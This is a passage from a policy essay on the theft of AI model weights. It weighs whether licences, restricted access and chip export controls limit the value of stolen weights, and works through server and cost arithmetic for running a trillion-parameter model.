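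A licence requirement mainly affects the owner of the weights. It can stop a developer from storing them in a poorly guarded foreign data centre or selling them to the wrong customer. It has little effect on thieves, who are already breaking the laws against hacking and stealing trade secrets.

### Do thefts make models harder to get?

Copying a model doesn't use it up, so the third link in the wildlife argument could hold for weights only if thefts, or the fear of them, led developers and governments to restrict access.

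The June letter is the clearest example of this. Because officials worried about diversion, customers worldwide lost access to two of the most capable models for up to 18 days. But no theft is known to have prompted the letter, and the restriction was too short to show whether scarcity would have led to more attempts at copying.

Developers have also hidden parts of their models to protect them from imitators. When OpenAI released its o1 model in 2024, it showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning and cited its competitive position as one reason. The full reasoning would have been excellent material for distillation.

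In July 2023, after the LLaMA leak, Meta published the weights of its next model, Llama 2, and let most companies use them commercially for free. Meta may have intended to do this anyway, so the leak may not have been the cause. But a spiral would require leaks to lead regularly to tighter access, and access became easier after the one large leak of a major American developer's weights.

Developers who publish weights also limit how scarce models can become. Even if American companies kept all their weights private, buyers could still download models from DeepSeek or Moonshot, whereas ivory buyers have no comparable free supply.

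### Stolen weights still need chips

Khawam argues that developers lose control of their weights once they publish them, and that export controls can then help only at the right chokepoints. The same should be true after a theft. Computing power is the most obvious chokepoint, because no one can use the weights without chips to run them on.

The trillion-parameter model in the earlier example needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory just to hold its weights. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so the model needs two servers with eight H100s each. A single B300 server has about 2,300 gigabytes, which is more than enough.

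Serving the public takes far more hardware. If one B300 server can produce 10,000 tokens a second by answering many people at once, it can produce 864 million tokens a day. If each user needs 20,000 tokens a day, that is enough for about 43,000 people. A service with 100 million users would need about 2,300 servers, which would cost nearly $1.3 billion at the American price and about $7.4 billion at the price in Shenzhen in late November.

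The value of stolen weights to a business therefore depends on how many chips it has. Suppose a better model would raise the income from each server by $100,000 a year, and the company expects to keep its lead for three months. The stolen weights are then worth $2.5 million to a company with 100 servers and $250 million to one with 10,000. Chip controls keep servers scarce, which makes stolen weights less valuable to a Chinese company even if the controls don't prevent the theft.

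This relationship also works in the other direction. A company with a better model earns more from each server, so it can pay more for smuggled servers. A successful theft of weights would therefore tend to raise the premium on chips. Both effects are inferences from the arithmetic, because no one has observed them in a known theft of frontier weights.

Chip controls are a poor substitute for securing the weights when the thief needs only a few copies of the model. An intelligence service that wanted to run ten copies for its own analysts could use ten smuggled B300 servers, which would cost about $32 million, or older chips it already had. It could also rent the hardware. Under the November 2026 limit on remote access, a foreign data centre can provide Chinese companies with the equivalent of about 95 eight-chip H100 servers without a licence, enough to run 47 copies of the model.

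China also has plenty of chips for such purposes, both smuggled chips and Huawei's. Engineers would need time to adapt an American model to Huawei's hardware, but DeepSeek already serves one of its own models on Huawei chips.

So chip controls can limit how widely a Chinese company could offer a stolen model and how much money it could make. But they can do very little to stop a government from using the model for a small, secret job, and such governments are also the hardest thieves for developers to keep out.
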